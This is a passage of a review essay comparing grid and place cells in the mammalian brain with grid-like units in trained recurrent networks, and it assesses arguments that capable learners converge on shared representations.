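# Grid Cells and Spatial Maps in Brains and Artificial Agents: Evidence of Universal Representations?

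## Spatial cells, path integration and four kinds of similarity

Grid cells are neurons in the mammalian brain that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves across a floor. Grid cells and place cells, which each fire in only one or a few locations, are part of a system that tracks where the animal is. John O'Keefe found place cells in rats in 1971, and May-Britt and Edvard Moser and their colleagues reported grid cells in 2005. O'Keefe and the Mosers shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for these discoveries.

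Since 2018, researchers have reported similar patterns in artificial neural networks. They trained networks to track the position of a simulated animal and found that some units were also active at regularly spaced locations. These are called grid-like units; the term "grid cell" refers only to neurons. Researchers disagree about why the resemblance arises. Some hold that capable learners form the same internal representations because the task favours one solution, a claim called universality. Others reply that researchers picked training goals and constraints that produce the resemblance. A third position is that brains and networks converge, but only when they face the same constraints.

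### Cells for place, direction, walls and distance

O'Keefe made his discovery with Jonathan Dostrovsky in the hippocampus, a structure in the temporal lobe that is also essential for forming memories. The Nobel Prize background paper *The Brain's Navigational Place and Grid Cell System* (2014) recounts that most researchers at the time recorded from animals performing restricted tasks. O'Keefe let his rats move freely, so he could see that a given neuron fired only when the rat was in one part of the enclosure, called the cell's place field. Different cells have different fields, which together cover the enclosure. When the rat enters a different environment, a different combination of place cells becomes active, and two cells with neighbouring fields in one room may have distant fields in another.

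Each head direction cell fires when the animal's head points in a particular direction, wherever the animal is. James Ranck described these cells in 1985 in the subicular area, beside the hippocampus. Border cells fire when the animal is near the walls of an enclosure. O'Keefe and colleagues predicted them from a theoretical model in 2000, and two groups found them in 2008 in the medial entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the input to the hippocampus.

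The Mosers had come to the same region by asking where place cells get their information. In 2002 they cut one of the routes by which entorhinal signals reach the part of the hippocampus where O'Keefe had found place cells, and the place fields there survived. A direct connection from the medial entorhinal cortex remained, so they began recording there. In boxes of ordinary size they saw neurons with several firing fields in no obvious order. The pattern became clear when Hafting, Fyhn and colleagues (2005), in *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex*, let rats run in a circular enclosure two metres across. Each cell's fields lay at the corners of equilateral triangles that tiled the whole floor. Researchers call this lattice triangular or hexagonal, since every field has six equidistant nearest neighbours. When the experimenters enlarged the enclosure, the number of fields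 grew and their density stayed the same.

The pictures behind this finding recur throughout the literature on networks. Researchers first divide the floor into small bins and compute the cell's average firing rate in each, which gives a rate map. To test for regularity, they slide a copy of the map over the original and record how well the two correlate at every displacement. The result is called an autocorrelogram, and for a triangular lattice it has a central peak with six others around it, 60 degrees apart. In 45 cells that Hafting and colleagues analysed, the distance from the centre to these six peaks ranged from 39 to 73 cm between cells, but its standard deviation within a single cell's grid was only 3.2 cm.

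A grid score condenses the autocorrelogram into one number. The analyst rotates the autocorrelogram about its centre and correlates it with the unrotated version. A triangular lattice matches itself well at 60 and 120 degrees and badly at 30, 90 and 150. A common version of the score is the lowest correlation at the first two angles minus the highest at the other three. A square lattice has a negative score because it matches itself at 90 degrees.

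### Four facts that a model has to match

*If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews theories about why grid cells exist and identifies four findings that any explanation should account for. One is the hexagonal lattice.

Grid cells come in groups whose firing patterns are shifted copies of one another. Hafting and colleagues found that cells recorded at the same spot in the brain had almost the same spacing and orientation (standard deviations of 2.1 cm and 1.8 degrees). The cells differed in phase, meaning where the lattice sits on the floor, and the phases were spread so evenly that even a handful of neighbouring cells covered most of the enclosure. A group of grid cells that share spacing and orientation and differ only in phase is called a module.

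An animal also has several modules. Establishing this took recordings from many more cells, because a small sample cannot distinguish a few discrete spacings from a smooth range. Stensola and colleagues (2012), in *The entorhinal grid map is discretized*, recorded up to 186 grid cells in individual rats and found that the cells fell into a small number of clusters with distinct spacing and orientation. Moser, Moser and Roudi (2014), in *Network mechanisms of grid cells*, reported that three or four modules are usually observed, that the total is probably below ten, and that spacing grows by a factor of about 1.42 from one module to the next. Dorrell and Whittington are less sure that this factor is constant, because measuring several modules at once is technically hard.

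Finally, conjunctive cells fire at the points of a hexagonal lattice, but only while the animal faces a particular direction. They lie mostly in deeper layers of the entorhinal cortex than the pure grid cells. They are important for understanding how the brain updates its estimate of position. Dorrell and Whittington know of no theory of why grid cells exist that predicts all four findings.

### Path integration

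Path integration, which sailors call dead reckoning, is keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements. An animal that knows its starting point, and its speed and heading at every moment, can work out where it is without seeing any landmark. *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (Burak and Fiete, 2009) cites experiments in which rats computed the straight path home after wandering one to three metres without external cues. The method's weakness is that errors accumulate as the movements are added up.

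Several lines of evidence connect grid cells to path integration. Hafting and colleagues recorded 33 grid cells during half an hour of total darkness, and the lattices persisted with unchanged spacing, though the fields became slightly displaced or blurred. This result is only suggestive because, as Burak and Fiete point out, the rats could still smell and touch their surroundings. Dorrell and Whittington describe a more direct experiment, in which mice lacked a type of glutamate receptor in the regions behind the hippocampus. The mice's grid cells were disrupted, their other spatial cells were intact, and they did worse on tasks that depend on path integration. Landmarks also matter. When Hafting and colleagues rotated a cue card on the wall by 90 degrees, the lattices of all 24 recorded cells rotated with it, so visual landmarks seem to anchor a pattern that movement signals maintain.

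Repeating lattices could let a brain represent many positions while keeping updates simple. A place code is easy to update because the active cell and the latest step together determine which cell should be active next, but it needs a cell for every position. If each cell instead had several randomly scattered fields, combinations of cells could mark many more positions, but one active cell and the latest step would no longer determine the next cell. The animal might be in any of that cell's fields, and a step north from each leads to a different neighbour, so the brain would have to learn the transition separately for every combination. The cells in a grid module are shifted copies of one another, so a step north from any field of one cell leads to a field of the same second cell. Updating is therefore as simple as in a place code, and the combination of several modules supplies the capacity.

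Yim, Sadun and colleagues (2021), in *Place-cell capacity and volatility with grid-like inputs*, use an idealised one-dimensional track of discrete positions, on which a module with period λ has λ cells that fire in turn. If three modules have periods 4, 5 and 7, and positions are numbered from 0, the active cell in each module is given by the remainder when the position is divided by that module's period. The code for position 23 is therefore its three remainders, (3, 3, 2).

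| Position | Period 4 | Period 5 | Period 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 23 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 24 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 25 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

One step forward from 23 gives (0, 4, 3). Each module advances by one independently of the others, wrapping round to 0 when it reaches its period. Digits in decimal notation are not independent in this way, because going from 99 to 100 requires a carry from one digit to the next.

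No module can tell the animal's position alone. A remainder of 3 in the module with period 4 fits positions 3, 7, 11 and so on. Adding the remainder of 3 in the module with period 5 leaves 3, 23, 43, 63, 83, 103 and 123 as candidates below 140, and of these only 23 leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 7. The code first repeats at position 140, the least common multiple of the periods. So 4 + 5 + 7 = 16 cells distinguish 140 positions, where a place code with one cell per position needs 140 cells. A further module with period 9 would bring the totals to 25 cells and 1,260 positions. The number of cells grows with the sum of the periods and the range with their product, provided the periods have no common factor. (Periods of 4 and 6 give a range of only 12.)

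Mathematicians call this a residue number system, and *Triangular lattice neurons may implement an advanced numeral system* (2006) proposed that grid cells might use one, within a year of their discovery. Real grids have two dimensions, noisy cells and periods that are not whole numbers, but the advantage remains. Fiete, Burak and Brookings (2008) calculated that modules with periods of roughly 1 to 10 metres can uniquely encode positions over a range vastly greater than any of those periods.

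The code's compactness makes it more vulnerable to noise and harder to read. If noise pushes the module with period 7 one step ahead, the code (3, 3, 2) becomes (3, 3, 3), which is the code for position 3, twenty positions away. In a place code, the same slip would cause an error of only one position. Fiete and colleagues suggest that the grid code's spare capacity could be used to correct such errors. To read the code, a downstream neuron that should fire only at position 23 can take input from the three cells active there, but two of them are also active at position 3. If the neuron simply adds its inputs, it will also respond at position 3, so it needs a threshold or some other nonlinear operation to fire only when all three cells are active. Dorrell and Whittington argue that many trained networks fail to develop more than one module for this reason, because their training rewarded codes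 that a simple weighted sum can read.

Neurons might carry out the update using conjunctive cells. In the models that Dorrell and Whittington regard as the most successful, each grid cell excites conjunctive cells with the same lattice, one for each heading. Each conjunctive cell sends its output to the grid cell whose lattice is shifted slightly in the direction of that heading. While the animal stands still, their effects cancel. When it heads north, the north-facing conjunctive cells receive more input than the rest and move the activity north. Burak and Fiete simulated a network of about 16,000 neurons with such direction-dependent connections and drove it with the recorded movements of a rat. Without noise, the network accumulated an error of less than 15 cm over 260 metres and 20 minutes, compared with a grid period of about 48 cm. With realistic variability in firing, they estimated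 that such networks could stay accurate for 10 to 100 metres.

### The standard experiment on artificial networks

Burak and Fiete designed the connections of their network by hand. The experiments at the centre of the dispute let training find the connections instead. They use a recurrent network, in which the activity of the internal or "hidden" units at one moment feeds into their activity at the next. In the usual form, the update is

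g(t + 1) = σ(W g(t) + I a(t) + b).

Here g(t) lists the activity of every hidden unit at time t, and a(t) is the simulated animal's velocity. W contains the strengths of the connections among hidden units, I contains the strengths of the connections from the velocity input, and b contains a constant for each unit. The function σ is a simple nonlinearity, often one that sets negative values to zero so that activities, like firing rates, cannot be negative.

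The network receives a sequence of velocities along a random path, and another set of connections converts the hidden activity into an output. The experimenters compare this output with a training target, which is some encoding of the true position, and an algorithm adjusts all the connections slightly to reduce the error. After many thousands of paths the network tracks position well, though nobody has specified how individual hidden units should respond. The experimenters then stop the training, run the network along a long path that covers the simulated floor, and average each hidden unit's activity in every bin. This produces the same kind of rate map that physiologists draw for rats, and the experimenters can compute a grid score from it in the same way.

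Researchers using this scheme have many choices to make. The target may be a pair of coordinates, a set of artificial place cells that each have a smooth bump of activity, or a centre-surround version in which a ring of suppression encircles each bump. Researchers also choose whether to allow negative activity, penalise strong connections, or add terms to the error that favour particular kinds of code. Dorrell and Whittington note that results have varied considerably with these decisions. They see this as the method's drawback, because any pattern found in the hidden units might come from any one of these choices.

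### Four levels at which two systems can match

To call a trained network similar to a brain is to leave open in what respect. At least four need separating.

The weakest kind of match is when two systems represent the same variable. A place code with 140 cells and the modular code with 16 carry the same information about position on the track, although they have little else in common. This match is almost guaranteed for a network in the standard experiment, because training rewards it for outputting position. It is informative only if the system was not trained on position.

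A stricter comparison concerns the geometry of the population activity. The activities of all N units at a given moment can be treated as the coordinates of a point in N-dimensional space, and this point traces a shape as the animal explores. For a module on a one-dimensional track, the shape is a closed loop because the activity returns to its starting state after one period. The activity of a grid cell module repeats along two independent directions, so its shape is a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A place code for a square room gives a sheet with edges. Comparisons at this level are based on which states are near which others, regardless of which unit does what.

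The tuning of single units, as seen in rate maps, can differ even when the geometry matches. A loop can arise from many cells that each have one bump of activity, or from two units whose activities follow a sine and a cosine wave. More generally, rotating the coordinate axes of the activity space preserves every distance but scrambles the rate maps. Hexagonal patterns can therefore appear in individual units only if something favours one set of axes. In the theories that Dorrell and Whittington review, a ban on negative activity or negative connections does this. Tuning can also match when the geometry differs. Some models that encode position without path integration produce units with good hexagonal rate maps, each of which could earn a high grid score, but the lattices fall into two groups rotated by 30 degrees from each other, so the units do not form a module.

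The remaining level of similarity is the mechanism that updates the code, meaning the process that turns the current activity and a velocity into the next activity. Rate maps are not enough to tell whether two systems share this mechanism, because they record where a unit is active, not what made it active. In the brain, the evidence points to conjunctive cells. In standard trained networks, the updating seems to be done instead by band cells, which are active in parallel stripes across the floor. Dorrell and Whittington report that such networks can still path-integrate without the grid-like units.

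## The argument that capable learners converge on the same structure

Many of the researchers who expect learning systems to converge started from problems other than navigation, either generalising from image-recognition networks or proving theorems about agents that predict or plan. Their arguments give good reason to expect that a capable learner in a room will encode its location, but none of them implies a hexagonal lattice without further premises.

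### Universality in interpretability research

Interpretability researchers study how trained networks produce their outputs. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) divided image-recognition networks into features and circuits. A feature is a unit, or a combination of units, that responds to some property of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A circuit is a group of features and the connections between them. Their universality claim is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks".

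Researchers already accepted that the first layer of a vision network learns Gabor filters, which respond to edges at a particular orientation. Olah and colleagues suspected that deeper layers are equally predictable. They had found curve detectors in four networks of different design, along with units that respond where fine detail meets a smooth region, but they called the claim speculative and their evidence anecdotal. Later results are mixed. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* reports that a few hundred shared features account for most of the classification accuracy in pairs of vision models, while *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* reports that different families of language model compare numbers with different circuits.

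To establish universality, Olah and colleagues wanted researchers to characterise features in several networks and then show that the same pattern of connections joins them. They did not consider correlated activity sufficient, because different features, such as detectors for fur and for dogs' bodies, can be active on many of the same pictures. Matching rate maps also fall short of this standard.

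They also speculated that brains might learn the same features as networks. They thought the best evidence would be a feature that researchers found first in a network and only later in an animal. However, physiologists had described grid cells thirteen years before the first reports of grid-like units in trained networks, so the modellers already knew what to look for.

Universality implies that two networks that track their position in a room well will contain analogous units with analogous connections. This is a strong prediction because it covers both single units and mechanism. But it predicts only that features found in one network will recur in others, so it gives no reason to expect hexagonal tuning in one learner until someone has found it in another.

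### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained with different goals on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name alludes to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and the networks learn to represent the things that cast them.

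The argument compares networks by which inputs produce similar responses in each, not by their individual units. A network turns each input into a vector, a list of its units' activities. The dot product of two such vectors measures how alike the network's responses to the two inputs are. The table of these values for all pairs of inputs is the network's kernel. Two networks are aligned if their kernels match, for instance if the same pictures are each other's nearest neighbours in both.

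Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence, one of which is the number of tasks. Each added task rules out some representations that were good enough for the earlier ones. An animal that only has to know whether it is in the warm half of a room needs just one bit of information. If it must also return to its nest, avoid the walls in the dark and find food it saw yesterday, it needs something close to its full position.

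Greater capacity is another reason to expect convergence. If a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it, so two large networks are more likely to converge on it. But Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* that universality presupposes a single global optimum. They hold instead that systems align to the extent that their constraints overlap.

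The remaining cause is a bias towards simplicity. A large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but deep networks tend to find simple fits even without an explicit penalty on complexity. Huh and colleagues expect this bias to grow with network size, which would keep large networks from arriving at different fits.

They prove convergence for one idealised case. The world is a sequence of discrete events, and each type of sensor converts every event into its own distinct observation, so that no information is lost. The learner has to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. If it does this as well as possible, and the world is smooth enough, the dot product of its vectors for observations a and b equals their pointwise mutual information (PMI), up to a constant:

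PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ].

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and P(a) P(b) is what it would be if a and b were independent. Since observations correspond one to one with events, a camera and a microphone yield the same PMI values. Learners trained on either one therefore end up with the same kernel.

In a room, the events can be the animal's successive positions. Suppose an animal steps left or right at random on a circular track of eight places. The chance of finding it at a given place and then at the next place to the left is 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/16. If successive positions were independent, the chance would be 1/64. The ratio is 4, so the PMI of these neighbours is log 4. Over a longer window, more distant places also occur together, but less often. Nearby places therefore get similar vectors, and the learner acquires a map of the track. The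 observations can be sights or smells, as long as no two places look or smell the same.

The proof determines the geometry of the code but not the tuning of its units, because two sets of vectors with identical dot products can still differ by a rotation or a reflection, which would scramble the rate maps. The geometry is also not obviously that of grid cells. In a single grid module, two positions one period apart produce identical activity, so the kernel cannot distinguish them. But if the animal takes longer than the time window to cross one period, it never occupies both positions within that window, and their PMI is low. Combining several modules avoids this mismatch over the range they can encode together, but the proof gives no reason to expect modules.

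Huh and colleagues also restrict their hypothesis to systems that perform well on many tasks. They allow that a special-purpose system may find shortcuts or use representations detached from reality. A recurrent network trained only to report its position is a special-purpose system, so the hypothesis does not predict that it will develop grid-like units and would not be refuted if it didn't. They add that robotics has not yet shown the convergence they see in vision and language. They suggest that networks may resemble brains because both have similar tasks and data, which is close to what Bosch and colleagues believe.

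Critics of the convergence argument say it is unclear what the representations converge on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) rejects the Platonic version partly for this reason, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also finds no consensus on what the shared object is. Space is an easier case than most because the animal's position is an obvious candidate. But *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on covariation cannot settle what a representation is about, and this problem applies to space too. A unit whose activity varies with position in a room also varies with the view from that position. To separate the two, an experimenter has to change one without the other, for example by turning off the lights.

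### Natural abstractions and natural latents

The researcher John Wentworth proposes the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that most of the concepts people use are natural abstractions. A natural abstraction is a summary of some part of the world that many different learners should find because of how the world is structured. Temperature is an example. A gas has an enormous number of molecules, but its temperature captures almost all the information that one region provides about a distant one.

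Wentworth and Lorell (2025) formalize part of this idea in *Natural Latents*. A latent is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain observations. Suppose that two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents, Λ for Alice and Λ′ for Bob. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever model he has chosen.

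Alice's latent has to meet two conditions. The mediation condition is that X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

Once Alice knows the temperature, looking at one region of the gas doesn't help her predict the other. The redundancy condition is that X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X₂ alone. With two parts, this means that either one can be missing. With more than two, requiring each part to suffice by itself is stricter than allowing any one part to be missing. For example, one roll of a loaded die reveals little about how it is loaded, so Wentworth and Lorell suggest treating a thousand rolls as two batches of five hundred. A latent that meets both conditions is called a natural latent.

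The central theorem about natural latents is that any variable satisfying mediation determines any variable satisfying redundancy. A redundant variable can be recovered from any one part, so it belongs to what the parts have in common, and a mediator accounts for everything they have in common. Therefore, if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, hers is a function of his. If both are natural, each is a function of the other, which means the two agents have the same variable under different labels.

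The converse also holds. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because each trivially mediates between the two. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's whichever he chooses, each part alone must determine it, which is the redundancy condition. Therefore, only natural latents carry the guarantee.

The theorem still applies when its conditions hold only approximately. In one worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, notes whether most flips came up heads, and then flips it another thousand times. The second batch almost always reveals the majority in the first, leaving an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits.

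This scheme applies to an animal that keeps track of its position. X₁ is its record of its own steps from a known starting point, and X₂ is what it currently sees. Suppose that every position has a distinct view and that the two sources share no information beyond position. If the view also depends on which way the animal faces, the latent has to include heading. The track of 140 positions described earlier, with modules of periods 4, 5 and 7, shows which summaries qualify when the animal is at position 23.

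| Summary the animal might keep | Do steps and view become independent? | Can it be recovered from the view alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The number 23 | Yes | Yes |
| One active place cell out of 140 | Yes | Yes |
| The three remainders (3, 3, 2) | Yes | Yes |
| The remainder 3 in the module with period 4 | No | Yes |
| The number 23 and the latest step | Yes | No |

A single module is not a natural latent, because it leaves out information that the steps and the view share. Both still indicate which of positions 3, 7, 11 and so on the animal occupies, so they remain correlated once the remainder is known. Position together with the latest step is not a natural latent either, because the step cannot be inferred from the view. The number, the place code and the full set of remainders are all natural latents, and each can be computed from either of the others, so the theorem gives no reason to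 expect a grid code rather than a place code.

It also does not guarantee that a learner will use a natural latent at all. Wentworth and Lorell offer two intuitions for why a learner might. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a system that predicts one thing from another through a narrow channel should tend to represent it. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a system that has to cope when one of its inputs fails should tend to track it. Both reasons fit an animal that must still know where it is after dark. However, Wentworth and Lorell's wider evidence for convergence includes the work of Huh and colleagues, so the two programmes do not support universality independently.

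Exact natural latents are also rare. If two corners of a room look identical, the view no longer determines the position. To remain redundant, the latent must then omit the difference between the corners, and it can no longer account for everything the steps and the view have in common.

### Theorems about world models

Two papers from Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory, set limits on the idea that an agent can act intelligently with no internal representation. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued for this idea in 1991, reasoning that the world is its own best model and an agent can therefore just react to what it senses.

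Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision based on some observations. The environment is a network of causes and effects, and an outside intervention can shift any variable in it. They prove that if the agent would decide almost optimally under every one of a large set of known shifts, an observer could reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from its decisions. The model's errors shrink as the decisions approach the optimum. The proof covers almost all environments in which the best decision depends on how the environment behaves, but it requires that the decision not change the environment. It would apply to a camera system that reports a rat's position. If the system stays accurate when someone moves the lamp or swaps the cue card, it must encode how the rat's position and the lighting produce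 the image. The theorem does not cover an animal that walks around, because each step changes the animal's own situation.

Moving agents are the subject of Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*. Their environment has a finite number of states, fixed probabilities of moving between them, and some route from every state to every other. The agent receives goals that consist of up to n steps in sequence, such as reaching the kitchen and then the charging point, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. An observer can then estimate P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

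√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the bound is about 0.22 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps.

In the proof, the agent chooses between bets. Suppose a robot on a slippery floor succeeds 70% of the time when it tries to move north from a certain tile. It must make ten attempts, and it can aim either for at most r successes or for more than r. Each option begins with a different first move, which shows which one the robot chose. When r = 6, it should aim for more than six successes (65% likely), and when r = 7, it should aim for at most seven (62% likely). The switch at 7 out of 10 reveals the 70% success rate, and more attempts would give a finer estimate. A robot that chooses such bets well for every tile and every action must encode the transition probabilities somewhere. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimizes only for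 the immediate result of its next action need not have learned them.

The theorem implies less about position than it seems to. It assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment, so an agent in a room always receives its position as an input. The agent must have learned how its moves change its position, which is half of path integration, but it never has to work out where it is. The observer also recovers the model from the agent's behaviour. The activity inside the agent produces that behaviour, so it must contain the same information, but that information could be in any format.

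Two extensions deal with agents that cannot see everything. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that the transition probabilities can still be recovered, even if the agent acts partly at random. But the goals in the proof have no time limit, and an agent that wanders at random eventually reaches every tile. Random wandering is therefore optimal after a well-chosen first move, and the agent can reach a goal without knowing that it has. It needs to know the odds of each move, but not its current location. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow success counted for less, and that goals stated in terms of observations would not always require a model.

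*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent needs different memories to act near-optimally in situations that look the same but call for different actions. Suppose two mazes have identical junctions, but the nest is down the left arm in one and the right arm in the other. An agent with the same goal and the same memory at both junctions chooses its turns with the same probabilities, so it must do badly in at least one maze. The closer it comes to optimal behaviour in both, the less its memories at the two junctions can overlap. The theorem assumes that the agent doesn't know which maze it is in and that the maze stays fixed, but the reasoning extends by analogy to two corners of one room that look alike but call for different turns. An animal that turns correctly at both corners must remember something that distinguishes them, though it can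 use the same memory for places that call for the same action towards every goal.

### From a recoverable position to a hexagonal lattice

Together, these arguments make it likely that an observer could recover position from the activity of any agent that navigates a room competently. However, they use different standards of sameness. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the Platonic hypothesis as convergence on one representation "up to some transform", so whether two representations count as the same depends largely on which transforms are allowed.

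The natural latents argument treats two representations as the same if a one-to-one relabelling turns one into the other, so a place code counts as the same as a grid code. The proof by Huh and colleagues allows representations to differ by rotations and reflections, so their rate maps may differ. The universality claim about features and circuits, unlike the other two, has no theorem behind it, but it is the only one strict enough to preserve the tuning of single units, since it allows little beyond renumbering them.

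A defender of convergence can close the gap by adding premises about the constraints on a learner. Firing rates cannot be negative, which favours some axes over others, and a grid code uses few cells and is easy to update. If the hexagonal version is the most efficient code for a floor, a bias towards simplicity might lead every capable learner to it. But a preference for sparse activity, which *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* identifies as an assumption behind some methods of comparing networks, would favour the place code. On the track of 140 positions, the place code has one cell in 140 active at a time, while the grid code has three in 16. The prediction therefore depends on how strongly a learner is pushed to limit cells, connections, activity and errors, and this may differ between a rat and a simulated network.

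None of these arguments is based on grid cells. Olah and colleagues draw their biological parallels from vision, Huh and colleagues argue mainly from vision and language models, and Wentworth and Lorell use gases, dice and coins as examples. Richens and colleagues test their theorem on randomly generated environments with 20 states, where position has no geometry. The appeal to grid cells comes from researchers who train networks to path-integrate, some of whom take grid-like units as a sign that the task itself favours one solution.

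## The evidence for convergence: networks that developed grid-like units

In 2018, two groups reported grid-like units in recurrent networks trained to track position. The networks differed in size, design and training targets, yet both developed lattices that nobody had built in. A third group then trained three kinds of network on the same targets, found the same patterns in all of them, and worked out mathematically why. Their theory is the strongest account of why different architectures develop the same patterns, and it identifies the conditions this depends on.

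### A network trained to output coordinates

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained a recurrent network of 100 units. At each step, the network received a simulated animal's speed and heading, and its two outputs had to match the animal's x- and y-coordinates. This target contained no place cells and nothing periodic. After training, the network tracked position accurately, and some units had rate maps with several patches of activity arranged in a regular lattice. Other units were active along a wall, in parallel stripes, or in stable patches with no obvious order.

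The lattices appeared only under particular training conditions. Cueva and Wei added random noise to every unit and often set the speed input to zero (on 90% of steps, for example), so the network had to hold its estimate of position despite the noise. They also penalised the squared activity of the units, a penalty they call a metabolic cost. When they left out either the noise or the penalty, grid-like units did not emerge. Real neurons are noisy and use energy to fire, so these conditions are reasonable, but they are additions to the task of path integration.

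The lattices were also usually rectangular in a square arena, whereas grid cells typically have triangular lattices even in square boxes. The networks' lattices came closer to triangular only in triangular and hexagonal arenas. Cueva and Wei suggested that the animals' history might explain the difference, since a laboratory rat has probably lived in enclosures of several shapes and each network was trained in only one. They proposed raising rats in a single square enclosure to see whether square lattices develop. The networks' grid-like units also had few periods across the arena and lacked the range of spacings found across an animal's several grid-cell modules.

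The order in which the units developed was closer to biology. Units that responded to walls appeared early in training and changed little afterwards, while grid-like units formed late. In rats, border cells are present about two weeks after birth, and grid cells mature at about four weeks. Cueva and Wei suggest that wall responses are easier for a network to learn, though they regard their training algorithm as biologically implausible.

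Walls also helped keep the network accurate. Its error stayed stable over paths at least 10,000 times longer than those in training, although noise should have made the error grow if the network relied on path integration alone. The simulated animal had to turn away whenever it reached a wall, and the network used the resulting change in movement to correct its accumulated error.

### A network trained to reproduce place cells

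In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), most of them at DeepMind, trained a network to produce the activity of simulated brain cells instead of coordinates. The target was the activity of 256 place cells and 12 head direction cells in a square arena 2.2 metres across. Each place cell had a Gaussian (bell-shaped) bump of activity, with its width set at only 1 cm. They justified using these cells as the target by noting that place and head direction cells lie close to grid cells in the brain and appear in young rats before grid cells mature.

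The velocity signals entered an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network in which learned gates control what the units retain. The LSTM fed a layer of 512 units, which fed the outputs. These units had no connections to one another. Each took a weighted sum of its inputs, so its activity could be negative. During training, a procedure called dropout silenced a random half of them at every step.

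After 15 seconds of movement, the trained network's estimate of position was off by 16 cm on average, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network. Banino and colleagues classed 129 of the 512 units (25%) as grid-like because their grid scores were above 0.37. They set this threshold by shuffling the patches of activity in each rate map and finding the score that only 5% of shuffled maps exceeded. The proportion of grid-like units was about five times what this test would produce by chance, but a later comparison with filtered noise cast doubt on how hexagonal the units were.

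The spacings of the 129 lattices ranged from 28 to 115 cm and fell into three clusters, centred on 47, 70 and 106 cm. Each centre is about 1.5 times the one before, close to the ratio of 1.42 reported for grid modules in rats. In a circular arena, however, the best fit had only two clusters, at 58 and 96 cm. Of the 512 units, 8.7% resembled border cells and 10.2% resembled head direction cells. The resemblance to head direction cells is less surprising, because the training target included head direction.

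To test whether the result was due to chance, Banino and colleagues retrained the network 100 times with different random starting weights and different target cells. Grid-like units appeared every time and made up 23% of the layer on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. When they trained the network without dropout, no grid-like units appeared. As in Cueva and Wei's experiment, the lattices depended on disturbing the units during training. The 100 retrainings all used the same architecture, type of target and training settings, so the result may still depend on those choices. Other researchers later examined this in much larger sweeps.

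Banino and colleagues then built the network into an agent that had to find goals in virtual environments. They trained the part that contained the grid-like code, which they call the grid network, by supervised learning, with the correct place and head direction activity as its target. It now received noisy velocity signals and, 5% of the time, an estimate of position based on vision. They used reward to train a separate recurrent network, the policy network, which took the grid-like code as an input and chose the agent's movements. The training signals from reward never reached the grid network, so they could not have shaped the code. The experiment therefore tests whether a grid-like code is useful to an agent that already has one, not whether reward alone would produce it.

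The grid-like code helped the agent navigate. In a maze of several rooms, Banino and colleagues report an average score of 347 points for this agent, 259 for an agent that received its true position as a place code, and 137 for a standard reinforcement learning agent. A professional game player, who had far less practice, scored 261. When doors in the maze opened and closed at random, the agent with the grid-like code scored 284, the place-code agent 91, the standard agent 49 and the human player 241. The agent with the grid-like code also took shortcuts as soon as they opened, including a corridor that it had never been able to enter. It stored the current grid-like code at each goal, and when the researchers replaced this stored code with the code for another location, the agent went there and circled. The researchers also trained a version of the agent to tolerate missing units. Silencing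 the quarter of its stored code with the highest grid scores reduced its average score to 126, while silencing a random quarter reduced it to 153, so the grid-like units contributed modestly more than the others.

### The same patterns in three architectures

The two groups used different architectures and different targets, so their results cannot separate the effect of architecture from the effect of target. In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019) separated these effects by training three architectures on the same targets. The first was a simple recurrent network like Cueva and Wei's, the second was an LSTM like Banino and colleagues', and the third was a single-layer network of a kind Dordek and colleagues studied in 2016. The single-layer network takes place cell activity as its input and compresses it into a few hidden units. It receives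 no velocity input and does not path-integrate.

All three developed similar patterns, which changed with the target and with whether hidden activity could be negative:

| Training target | Can hidden activity be negative? | Pattern in all three networks |
|---|---|---|
| Broad Gaussian bumps | Yes | Square lattices |
| Centre-surround | Yes | Irregular patches, occasionally hexagonal |
| Centre-surround | No | Regular hexagonal lattices |

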